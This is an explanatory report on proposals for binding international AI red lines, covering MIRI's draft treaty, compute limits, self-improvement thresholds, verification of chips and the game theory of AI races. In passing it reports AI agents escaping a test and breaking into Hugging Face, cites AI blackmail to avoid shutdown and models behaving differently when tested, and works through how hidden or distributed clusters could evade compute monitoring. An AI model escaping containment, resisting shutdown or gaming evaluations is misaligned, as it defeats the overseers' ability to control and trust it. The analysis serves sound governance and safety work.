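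On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He called on countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines "at a minimum", with independent verification (Türk, 2026, *Volker Türk opening statement*). Including supply-chain countries gives a say to places with no leading AI company, such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips.

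Türk did not list the red lines, but he called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. By that standard, the OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July are already too powerful. In the same speech, he backed an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement.

A week later, Türk wrote to governments and AI companies that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). According to Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Türk also urged countries in the letter to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe.

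AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety alongside diplomatic events, makes the same demand in its *Statement on RSI 2026* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), dated 24 September 2026. It wrote the statement with CeSIA and The Future Society, which had both declined to endorse any particular line in 2025, so choosing this one was a change of approach for them. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed.

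The statement notes that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on self-improvement. It asks governments to use those limits to set a common threshold, which independent experts would verify, but does not propose a specific one. It also asks for an authority that can require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems used only internally. Covering internal use matters for self-improvement because a company could use an unreleased model to build its successor, and it is uncertain how far the AI Act applies to models that are not for sale.

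In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a broader rule: no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He also wants governments to license frontier AI. Developers would first have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. The proposal therefore works more like the approval of a new medicine than a permanent ban, although the rule, taken literally, might forbid many systems that already exist.

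### Proposals for a full treaty

The campaign group ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, which its *Superintelligent AI* defines as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign.

Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026) that the US should ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with other countries. Members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter non-members. Miotti thinks governments should act soon, because better algorithms and chips may eventually make superintelligence cheap enough to build in secret.

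The article does not specify how advanced a model companies could still train. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft Miotti co-wrote, had proposed a way to set this limit, which was to ban AI development above a set amount of computing power.

The most detailed draft, published in November 2025, comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes each of the draft's 15 articles.

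Article I forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. Since nobody knows exactly how much training would produce superintelligence, the draft also sets limits far below the largest current training runs. Its limits and those in the AI Act both depend on training compute, measured in floating-point operations:

| Training compute | MIRI's draft | AI Act |
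|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring | Usually no duties for the model |
| Above 10^23 | Also bans further training of an existing model on this scale | Documentation, copyright policy, training data summary |
| Above 10^24 | Bans all training, with exceptions for some narrow purposes | The same |
| Above 10^25 | The same ban | Also risk assessment, incident reports and security |

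The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, falls below the Act's threshold for systemic risk, but MIRI's draft would ban training it.

The draft would also move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. To reach the limit of 10^24, a hidden cluster just small enough to escape the rule would need:

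10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Better algorithms could produce more capable AI with the same amount of computing, so the draft also restricts research. Signatories would have to ban work on training methods that would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing it needs. They would also have to control research into more efficient AI chips. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow applications would remain legal.

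The US and China would run the agreement at first, through a council that decides unanimously. A technical body under them would monitor training and could change the thresholds. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence and other measures failed, signatories could attack its facilities, including by military force. A signatory could withdraw with 12 months' notice.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not exist. The draft gives no test for when superintelligence would be safe to build, so the ban on building it would last until members changed the agreement or left it.

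### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and development

Besides limits on uses, behaviours and development, some of these proposals limit capabilities. Self-improvement shows how much the choice matters, because a government could write a rule against it in any of the four ways:

- **A use:** companies may not use AI to design more capable AI without supervision.
- **A behaviour:** an AI system must not start to train a successor unless a person has approved it.
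- **A capability:** no AI system may be able to train a more capable successor by itself.
- **Development:** nobody may work towards such a system.

A laboratory whose model could build a successor but had never tried to would break only the last two rules. If the laboratory was still training the model and the model could not yet build a successor, the laboratory would break only the last rule.

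The examples involving nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, social scoring and impersonation are limits on use. The limits on superintelligence and training compute are limits on development. The rest are harder to sort. Only the Beijing line on power seeking is clearly a limit on behaviour, though campaigners usually describe all the Beijing lines that way. The lines on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system should "be able to" do, and the line on weapons restricts how much help it can give.

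A rule on capability would be harder for developers to comply with than a rule on behaviour. Suppose a model could hack a power station, but its developer has trained it to refuse and blocks any such request. The developer has complied with a rule on behaviour, but would have to remove the ability to comply with a rule on capability. Removing it might also make the model worse at finding security flaws for people to fix. However, a rule on behaviour gives no protection once a thief has copied the model and removed the safeguards.

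### Where the proposals conflict

A company could follow every limit on use in the Global Call and still train a superintelligence. MIRI's limits on training, which are meant to prevent superintelligence, would still let a government score its citizens or use autonomous drones, since the models for these can be small. In his speech, Türk mentioned reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August 2026.

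A government could accept both kinds of ban, but the arguments for them rest on different views of whether people can control very capable AI. A limit on use can work only if a person decides what the system does and the law can deter that person. Miotti argues that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and that no technical solution is in sight. If so, a list of forbidden uses would not stop it. Bengio is confident that scientists can create AI that can be shown to remain under human control. If he is right, a strict limit on computing would also block safe systems that could cure diseases, unless the technical body made an exception for them.

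The proposals also differ in how much they would restrict AI development. The Global Call's organisers present red lines as a lowest common denominator that would let safe innovation continue. MIRI's draft would stop companies from training new models like those they already sell. Its limit is 10^24 operations, and according to the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that by 2025. This may explain why the Global Call's examples don't include a ban on superintelligence, although Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, signed the call.

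The proposals also differ on who would make decisions and what would be made public. Bengio told the Security Council that decisions that affect everyone should be made by everyone, whereas MIRI's draft gives the US and China a veto each. AI Safety Connect wants auditors to be free to publish their findings, but MIRI's draft would keep the results of the technical body's tests of new models secret by default.

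These differences matter less if governments proceed in stages. MIRI's plan starts with a limit on use, in which the US and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Limits on training would come later, after both countries had shared information and tested ways to check compliance. The risk is that governments agree on the first stage and go no further.

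### How the lines compare with EU law

In the table below, "Code of Practice" marks a risk that providers who follow the Code must assess and keep to a level they can justify. The Code does not ban any use of AI outright, although *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* presents it alongside the Act's bans as setting red lines for uses of AI.

| Proposed line | Forbids | EU law |
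|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear weapons | Use | Absent: military AI is exempt |
| Weapons that kill without human control | Use | Absent: military AI is exempt |
| Social scoring | Use | Banned if it leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated bad treatment |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Partly banned: scraping faces for databases, and live facial recognition by police, with exceptions |
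| AI that poses as a human | Use | Allowed, but providers must design chatbots to disclose that they are AI |
| Child sexual abuse material | Use and behaviour | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Mass manipulation | Use | Banned if it meets conditions such as likely significant harm; also Code of Practice |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Capability | Code of Practice |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | Capability | Code of Practice |
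| Self-replication and self-improvement | Capability | Code of Practice, as a possible loss of control |
| Power seeking by AI | Behaviour | Code of Practice, as a possible loss of control |
| Deceiving developers or regulators | Capability | Mostly Code of Practice; banned only if it meets the conditions for manipulation |
| AI that people can't shut down | Development | Code of Practice; high-risk systems also need effective human oversight |
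| Superintelligence | Development | Absent as a ban |
| Training above a compute limit | Development | Absent: high compute brings duties, not a ban |

EU law is strictest where AI harms identifiable people, such as a child in an abusive image or a resident with a low social score. For dangers that could kill very large numbers of people, the law mostly relies on companies to manage the risk, or doesn't apply at all. This follows from the Act's origins in product-safety law and from the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The EU could not ban AI control of nuclear weapons by amending Article 5, because France, its only member with nuclear weapons, would have to agree to the ban as a state.

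### What the EU's bans could contribute

The Act's main contribution to an international text would be its precise wording. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding, and governments can easily agree to those terms while meaning different things by them. Article 5 of the Act sets out when social scoring is illegal, and the Commission's guidelines give examples of legal and illegal scoring. Negotiators might reject the EU's conditions, but they would have specific wording to debate.

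The two bans added in 2026 may be the most useful model for a treaty, because they make the providers of general image generators responsible for adequate safeguards. A treaty could do the same for biological weapons by forbidding companies to release any system that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably gives substantial help in making such a weapon. Companies would then have to prevent the harm, and a prosecutor would not have to show that they wanted anyone to build a weapon.

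This approach would need to be stricter for weapons, because the EU's rule tolerates rare failures as long as the provider fixes them. A single set of working instructions for a dangerous virus could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and fixing the failure afterward would not undo their release.

The bans also show that negotiations can add exceptions to an absolute rule. Even the EU's 27 governments, which have similar legal systems, insisted on police exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition. Almost 200 governments would probably ask for more exceptions, especially on surveillance.

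The EU's bans offer little help with superintelligence because they don't cover development. The Code of Practice is a better starting point because it can require a provider to stop developing a model. But each provider largely sets its own limit, and an international red line would need the same limit for every company and country.

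## How could a red line be defined and checked?

A red line such as "AI must not escape human control" describes a danger without specifying when a company must stop. To turn it into a rule, governments would have to decide exactly what to forbid, what to measure, who measures it, where to set the limit, and what happens to a company that exceeds it.

Drink-driving laws have all five parts. They forbid driving while impaired. Police can't measure impairment directly, so the laws use blood alcohol as an indicator. The limit is low enough that most drivers reach it before they are badly impaired. The police do the testing, and a driver who fails can lose their licence. Some people drive badly even when they are under the limit, but the rule works because the test is quick and hard to dispute.

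AI has no equivalent of the breath test that shows whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. But Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Their model covers the development process as well as the finished product, which matters because some dangers arise inside the laboratory.

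In *Chapter 8* of an essay on superintelligence, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes AI that governments should prohibit from AI they should manage. Rules for managing AI can have grey areas, but a prohibition needs a precise definition and a practical way to check compliance. Yet nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University.

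### An example: limiting self-improvement

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI development, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace. A limit on recursive self-improvement might look like this, though the numbers are only illustrations:

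| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbidden thing | AI systems direct the development of more capable ones without real human review |
| Indicators | The share of research that AI does without people, and how much AI speeds research up |
| Threshold | Half of the research, or a doubling of its speed |
| Who measures | Auditors who work inside the company and report to an international body |
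| Consequence | The company stops AI-directed research until it shows that people are back in control |

A red line on automated AI development has to target systems that choose what to try, run the experiments and decide what goes into the next model. Forbidding all "AI that improves AI" would be too broad, because developers already use AI to write their code.

The two indicators are related. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster than people, and each task has to wait for the one before. Then:

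speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If AI works 20 times faster than people, automating half of the work makes research about 1.9 times as fast. Automating 90% makes it about 7 times as fast, and automating 99% about 17 times. The remaining human work limits the speed-up until hardly any of it is left. A limit of 90% would therefore be risky, since an auditor who mistook 95% for 90% would miss an increase in the speed-up from about 7 times to about 10.

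The faster the speed-up grows, the earlier the limit must apply. Suppose governments consider a tenfold speed-up dangerous. If the speed-up doubles every six months, a company will pass the limit of two about 14 months before it reaches ten. If it doubles every two months, governments will have less than five months' warning.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that developers report to the US government each quarter on how far they have automated AI research, using metrics that auditors can check. They would also report material changes within four business days. Quarterly reports would probably be enough in the slower case, but in the faster one a report could arrive three months after the company passed the limit, leaving less than two months to check the figures and stop the research.

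A company could manipulate the first indicator by choosing what to count. For example, AI agents might launch 900 of a laboratory's 1,000 experiments in a month, while people launch the 100 largest, which use 80% of the computing power. AI's share would then be 90% by number but 20% by computing power. The company could also have an employee approve each of the agents' plans after a ten-second glance. Auditors could see how long the employee spent on each plan and how often the employee rejected one, but they would struggle to tell whether the employee understood the plans.

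The speed-up is easier to misread, because nobody can observe how fast the laboratory would have worked without AI. Auditors could time similar tasks with and without AI, but a company that wanted a low figure could give them tasks that AI does badly. Auditors could instead look at the results of the research. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. A much faster fall might mean that AI had taken over the research, but it might also come from one good human idea. The same draft credits the transformer, the human-invented design behind today's language models, with about two years' worth of progress by itself.

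In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a simpler indicator, the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Companies would disclose this share regularly, and independent auditors would verify it. The company in their example uses 64% of its computing power this way and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, but they expect that delay alone would be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

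Auditors can count computing power more easily than they can judge research, but a company might relabel capabilities work as safety work. The cap also allows more computing power as the company grows. Once the company's total reaches 4.3 times its starting level, 15% of it equals about 64% of the original total.

A proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act, would create licensed verification organisations to assess the largest developers. The Department of Commerce would set standards for these organisations' expertise and independence from the developers, according to FAI, an American think tank. This might work well within the US, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an auditor licensed by the US government. A treaty would need joint inspectors or inspectors from each side.

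The consequence should follow from the measurement without a new round of negotiations, since the research could continue while governments argued.

### Which indicator works best?

Training compute, which the EU already uses, is the only main indicator that a regulator can use before a model exists. MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but note that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training. Inspectors can also compare the compute a company reports with the number of chips it owns. But compute is a poor indicator of self-improvement, because an existing model could do AI research for months without anyone starting a training run above the limit.

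Capability evaluations measure something closer to the danger. A tester can give a model real research tasks and see how many it completes without help. But a poor result may mean only that the tester gave the model the wrong tools or too little time, and models can behave differently when tested. Tests also carry risks, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one.

The same incident shows that observed behaviour can be a more convincing indicator than any laboratory score, but the proof that agents would attack an outside organisation came only after they had attacked one. Auditors can look for smaller violations in a company's logs, although rare ones are easy to miss. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no violation, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A company that runs a million sessions a day could still have almost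 1,000 violations daily. That rate might be tolerable if the violation is a chatbot failing to disclose that it is AI, but not if it is helping someone with biological weapons.

In a safety case, the developer has to argue, with evidence, that its system will not cross the red line. The IDAIS Beijing statement lists rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do this. The main advantage is that missing evidence counts against the developer, but the developer also chooses the evidence and knows far more than the reviewer.

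Proofs would help, but MIRI's researchers describe the inner workings of trained models as effectively opaque, so most safety cases will have to rely on evaluations and will have the same weaknesses as those evaluations. The closest equivalent to a safety case in EU law is the Model Report under the Code of Practice. The reviewer must also be able to demand more evidence, as the AI Office did with OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-in.

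A treaty would probably need all four. The amount of compute a developer uses could determine whether it has to report, and a safety case backed by outside evaluations could determine whether it may continue. Incidents would show where the rule had failed.

### How MIRI's compute limits would erode

MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, partly because they are slow. It calculates that a hidden cluster of that size could reach 10^22 operations, where its monitoring of training starts, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24, where its ban starts. (The earlier estimate of five years assumed 16-bit arithmetic. The draft assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast, and somewhat more efficient use of the chips.)

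Better algorithms would weaken these limits even if everyone obeyed them. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the ban would have to drop from 10^24 to about 10^23 after two years just to keep models at the same level. After five years it would have to be:

10^24 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21

A hidden 16-chip cluster could reach this level in about three days, and monitoring starts only above it. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. If they slowed progress to 50% a year, the limit would need to fall only to about 1.3 × 10^23 after five years.

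Distributed training is a more immediate problem. Normally, a large model is trained on thousands of chips in one building, which exchange data constantly over very fast connections. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends a compressed summary of the changes to the other sites over an ordinary internet connection. A company could split a large run among many clusters that are each too small to register. MIRI's draft forbids this, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were working together.

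Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from MIRI itself, simulated what such evasion would cost with up to two years of training:

| Training compute | Hidden clusters | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 (the EU's presumption of systemic risk) | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

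The models would be worse than these figures suggest. A small cluster has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only about as good as a normal run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The higher figures are also uncertain, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The evidence is firmer for MIRI's own limit, which is only about twice the size of that run.

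The draft also limits the memory of unmonitored clusters, which rules out the 34 clusters in the table. But 23 clusters of 16 H100s would comply, and with a faster internet connection they could also reach 10^25 operations, for less money. The resulting model would be only as good as one trained more efficiently with less than half as many operations.

The gap may widen. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports evidence that these methods work better as models grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade, and cites a sceptic who thinks governing AI computing would require total control of distributed computing in general. Rahman is more hopeful and argues chip registers, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make such runs detectable again.

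### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to establish that a country has declared all its AI chips, and that the declared chips are being used only as their owners say. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups the available methods by whether they rely on mechanisms on the chips, devices around them, or people.

| Method | What it can reveal | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use |
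| Electricity records | Small sites that run day and night | Utilities already find cryptocurrency mines this way |
| Chip registers | Who owns chips and where they are | Could start from sales records |
| Gate checks and cameras | Chips that enter or leave a site | Within two years |
| Inspectors and embedded auditors | Equipment, code and working practices | Normal in US nuclear power plants |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false reports | Some channels exist, including the AI Office's |
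| Re-running declared work | Whether chips did what their owner reported | Needs research |
| Controls built into chips | Location, connections and amount of computing | Secure versions need years of research |

Chip registers are promising because few companies make the parts. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so inspectors could track new AI chips from the factory. Chips already in use are harder to find. MIRI's researchers think intelligence services could locate sites with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to locate.

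Electricity records might reveal these smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that a 16-chip cluster, including cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households use. That practically rules out hiding one in a home. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the US use that much on average, but most of them use far less at night, whereas a training run draws power day and night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had a similarly constant load.

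Utilities have found hidden sites of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The power company compared the electricity it sent down each line with the amount its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. This check finds unmetered electricity, so an AI developer could avoid it by paying for its power.

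It could also hide a cluster inside a factory that uses at least five times as much power. Inspectors would then have to visit suspicious factories. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about 30,000 visits a year in the US, roughly as many as the country's workplace safety inspectors make. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites worldwide, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026).

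Hiding a training run gets much harder as the model gets bigger. A run of 10^27 operations would need about 20,000 H100s for two years and 32 megawatts of power. Satellites can easily detect a site of that size, and only about 50 industrial plants in the US use enough electricity to disguise it. These results apply best to a private company hiding from its government. A government that wanted to cheat could falsify grid records or generate power separately, which Parshall's study leaves out.

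### Checking what the chips are doing

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace of a forbidden computation. A chip used to answer customers' questions can later be used to train a banned model.

Inspectors can make cheating harder with fairly simple equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates jointly monitoring a data centre's gates to stop anyone removing chips as highly feasible. Inspectors could also require slow cables in a data centre that is only supposed to run models for customers, because current training methods need much faster connections between chips than answering questions does. Slow cables will become a less reliable safeguard as distributed training improves.

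To check permitted training, inspectors could ask for the code and data, re-run randomly chosen parts and compare the results with the company's records. If the records were false for 5% of the parts, inspectors who re-ran 60 parts would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. Re-running parts wouldn't reveal work the company had left out of its records, so inspectors would also have to compare the declared work with the site's total computing and power use.

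Controls on the chips could replace some of these visits. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to approved partners, or that stop after a set amount of computing until an authority renews their licence. Other chips could be roughly located by having a trusted server send them a coded question and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. Someone could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer than it is.

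MIRI's draft cites an estimate that controls able to withstand secret tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, and reports no known significant progress since then. *Article VII*, an online commentary on the draft from If Anyone Builds It, warns that owners could probably bypass remote monitoring on current chips, so inspectors would have to be on site.

### Military programmes, open models and trade secrets

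If a treaty exempted military AI, as the AI Act does, a government could evade the treaty by moving a banned project to a military laboratory. MIRI's draft covers military sites, but at sensitive ones it would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but checks would be weakest at the sites where a government has the most to hide. Critics such as NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, say that China would cheat while American companies obeyed the law. If they are right, a treaty couldn't rely on each country to police itself.

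Open-weight models are harder to control because a developer can't recall copies of a model it has published. MIRI's draft counts 50 to 100 existing models above its limit of 10^24 operations and accepts that people will keep using the open ones. It would ban further training above 10^23 operations to prevent anyone from improving them much. This may be its easiest limit to break. The draft says a 16-chip cluster can perform 10^22 operations in a week, so a hidden cluster of that size would reach the limit in about ten weeks. For open models, a red line on capabilities would have to apply before publication, and testers would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

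Inspections also threaten trade secrets. Under MIRI's draft, companies would have to show inspectors all the code and data for monitored training runs. The inspectors would work on site, the system would log what they looked at, and they couldn't take any files away. But they could still remember a clever training method and pass it on. The company would then lose an advantage, and other developers could do more with the computing they were allowed, which would weaken the limit on computing.

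*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that such problems make each other worse. More access gives more assurance but reveals more secrets, and better AI tools let inspectors infer more from the same records. If governments restrict access to protect secrets, opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand more inspections.

Daley therefore examines a more modest agreement, in which the US and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, without limiting what either could build. The body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access to a site only if something looked wrong. Special hardware could in principle confirm how a company had used its chips without revealing the training method. A declared run could still produce a dangerous model, but the other country would at least know that the run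 was under way.

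## What are the arguments for and against binding international prohibitions?

Most of the dispute is about bans on developing AI, especially superintelligence. Few people argue that AI should be allowed to launch nuclear weapons, but a ban on development is harder to accept because it would stop companies from making something that might be safe and useful.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments normally let people use a technology, punish those who do harm with it and improve the rules afterwards. This works only if society survives the first mistakes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers accept that humanity could probably survive cyberattacks, mass unemployment and even new biological weapons, but they think AI capable enough to take power away from people permanently would plausibly lead to extinction.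 They argue that even a 10% chance of this justifies a halt. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The most serious reply concerns the people who will die without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering risky surgery. The simplest version of the argument assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

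(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The model also counts only people who are alive now, not future generations. And it treats a 97% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, which hardly anyone would accept. *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, includes a defence of this approach as one part of a fuller ethical view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the paper's conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom expects older people to gain most from an early launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

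In Bostrom's longer models, humanity can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, but if the risk is extreme and research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level AI and pausing briefly before full deployment. The argument therefore counts against a decades-long ban, like the one MIRI's researchers think might be necessary, but much less against a pause of a few years. MIRI's draft would also keep some of the benefits by allowing AI for narrow purposes.

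### Why national bans may not be enough

A virus designed with AI in one country could kill people in every other country. Aguirre points out that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving. MIRI's researchers estimated in late 2025 that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

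This argument is strong for international rules on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but weak for a treaty on social scoring, because a government that scores its own citizens mostly harms people at home. The EU has banned the practice without waiting for other countries. A global ban on social scoring would have to be justified on human rights grounds instead.

### The arithmetic of a race

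Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's. The scores are only illustrative.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

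A treaty can change the outcome by punishing a state that races. The chance of detection times the penalty has to be more than 1. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a secret project, the penalty must be above 2. At a 10% chance, it must be above 10, far more than the state could gain by winning. Since there is a limit to how severely anyone can punish the US or China, better detection probably matters more than harsher penalties.

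Companies face the same problem, because believing that a race is dangerous isn't enough to make a company leave it. MIRI's researchers cite Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has estimated a 10–25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and Elon Musk, who has explained joining the race by saying that it would happen anyway.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, quotes two writers who think a treaty would fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope for one "fanciful", because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is not a precedent, because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas those who fear superintelligence think that building it is the same as using it. A country that kept to the treaty would then have nothing to retaliate with.

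### If states think racing is dangerous

The scores above leave out the possibility that the winner loses control of its AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND, add a cost that both countries pay if either of them races. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.) Suppose this expected cost is 2:

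| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does better by racing, getting −1 instead of −2. Both states could therefore settle on holding back without the threat of punishment, but they could also get stuck in a race because neither trusts the other.

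The amount of trust they need depends on the danger. Call the expected cost *d*. Holding back gains a state *d* − 1 if the other does the same and loses it 1 if the other races. It is therefore the better choice when the chance that the other state holds back is more than:

1 ÷ *d*

If the harm from racing is 2, each state will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If the harm is 10, a 10% chance is enough. If it is below 1, racing is always better, as in the original example. In a dangerous race, inspections therefore also reassure governments that have no wish to cheat.

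The forum post includes a similar calculation of how likely disaster must be before an agreement becomes stable. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, its probability must be above 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. A reader commenting under *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* objects that some leaders might value winning much more than the calculation assumes, for instance because they hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death.

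Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model, in which one state can be ahead and a state that races to victory has a 15% chance of losing control. For two evenly matched states that both expect the winner to take everything, and that are fairly sure how to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

| How bad loss of control is, compared with the value of winning | What the states do |
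|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both hold back if they trust each other |
| More than about 8.9 times | Each holds back whatever the other does |

If one state is well ahead, it may hold back while the other races, because the weaker state sees racing as its only chance to win.

These results probably make restraint look too easy. In the model, a state that "pauses" is still working on superintelligence with maximum safety, so it can win, which it couldn't do under a real ban. Two of the paper's authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. But the main result doesn't depend on the details, since Abraham and colleagues reach it with a simpler model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, likewise concludes that accumulating risks could create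 conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, then a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

All this requires both governments to see the danger. Suppose A puts the expected loss at 10 and B puts it at 0.5. B expects a payoff of 3.5 from racing alone and 3 from holding back, so it races. A then does better by racing too, even though it believes the result will be terrible. One government that thinks the danger is small is enough to start the race, which is why campaigners put so much effort into persuading leaders that the danger is real.

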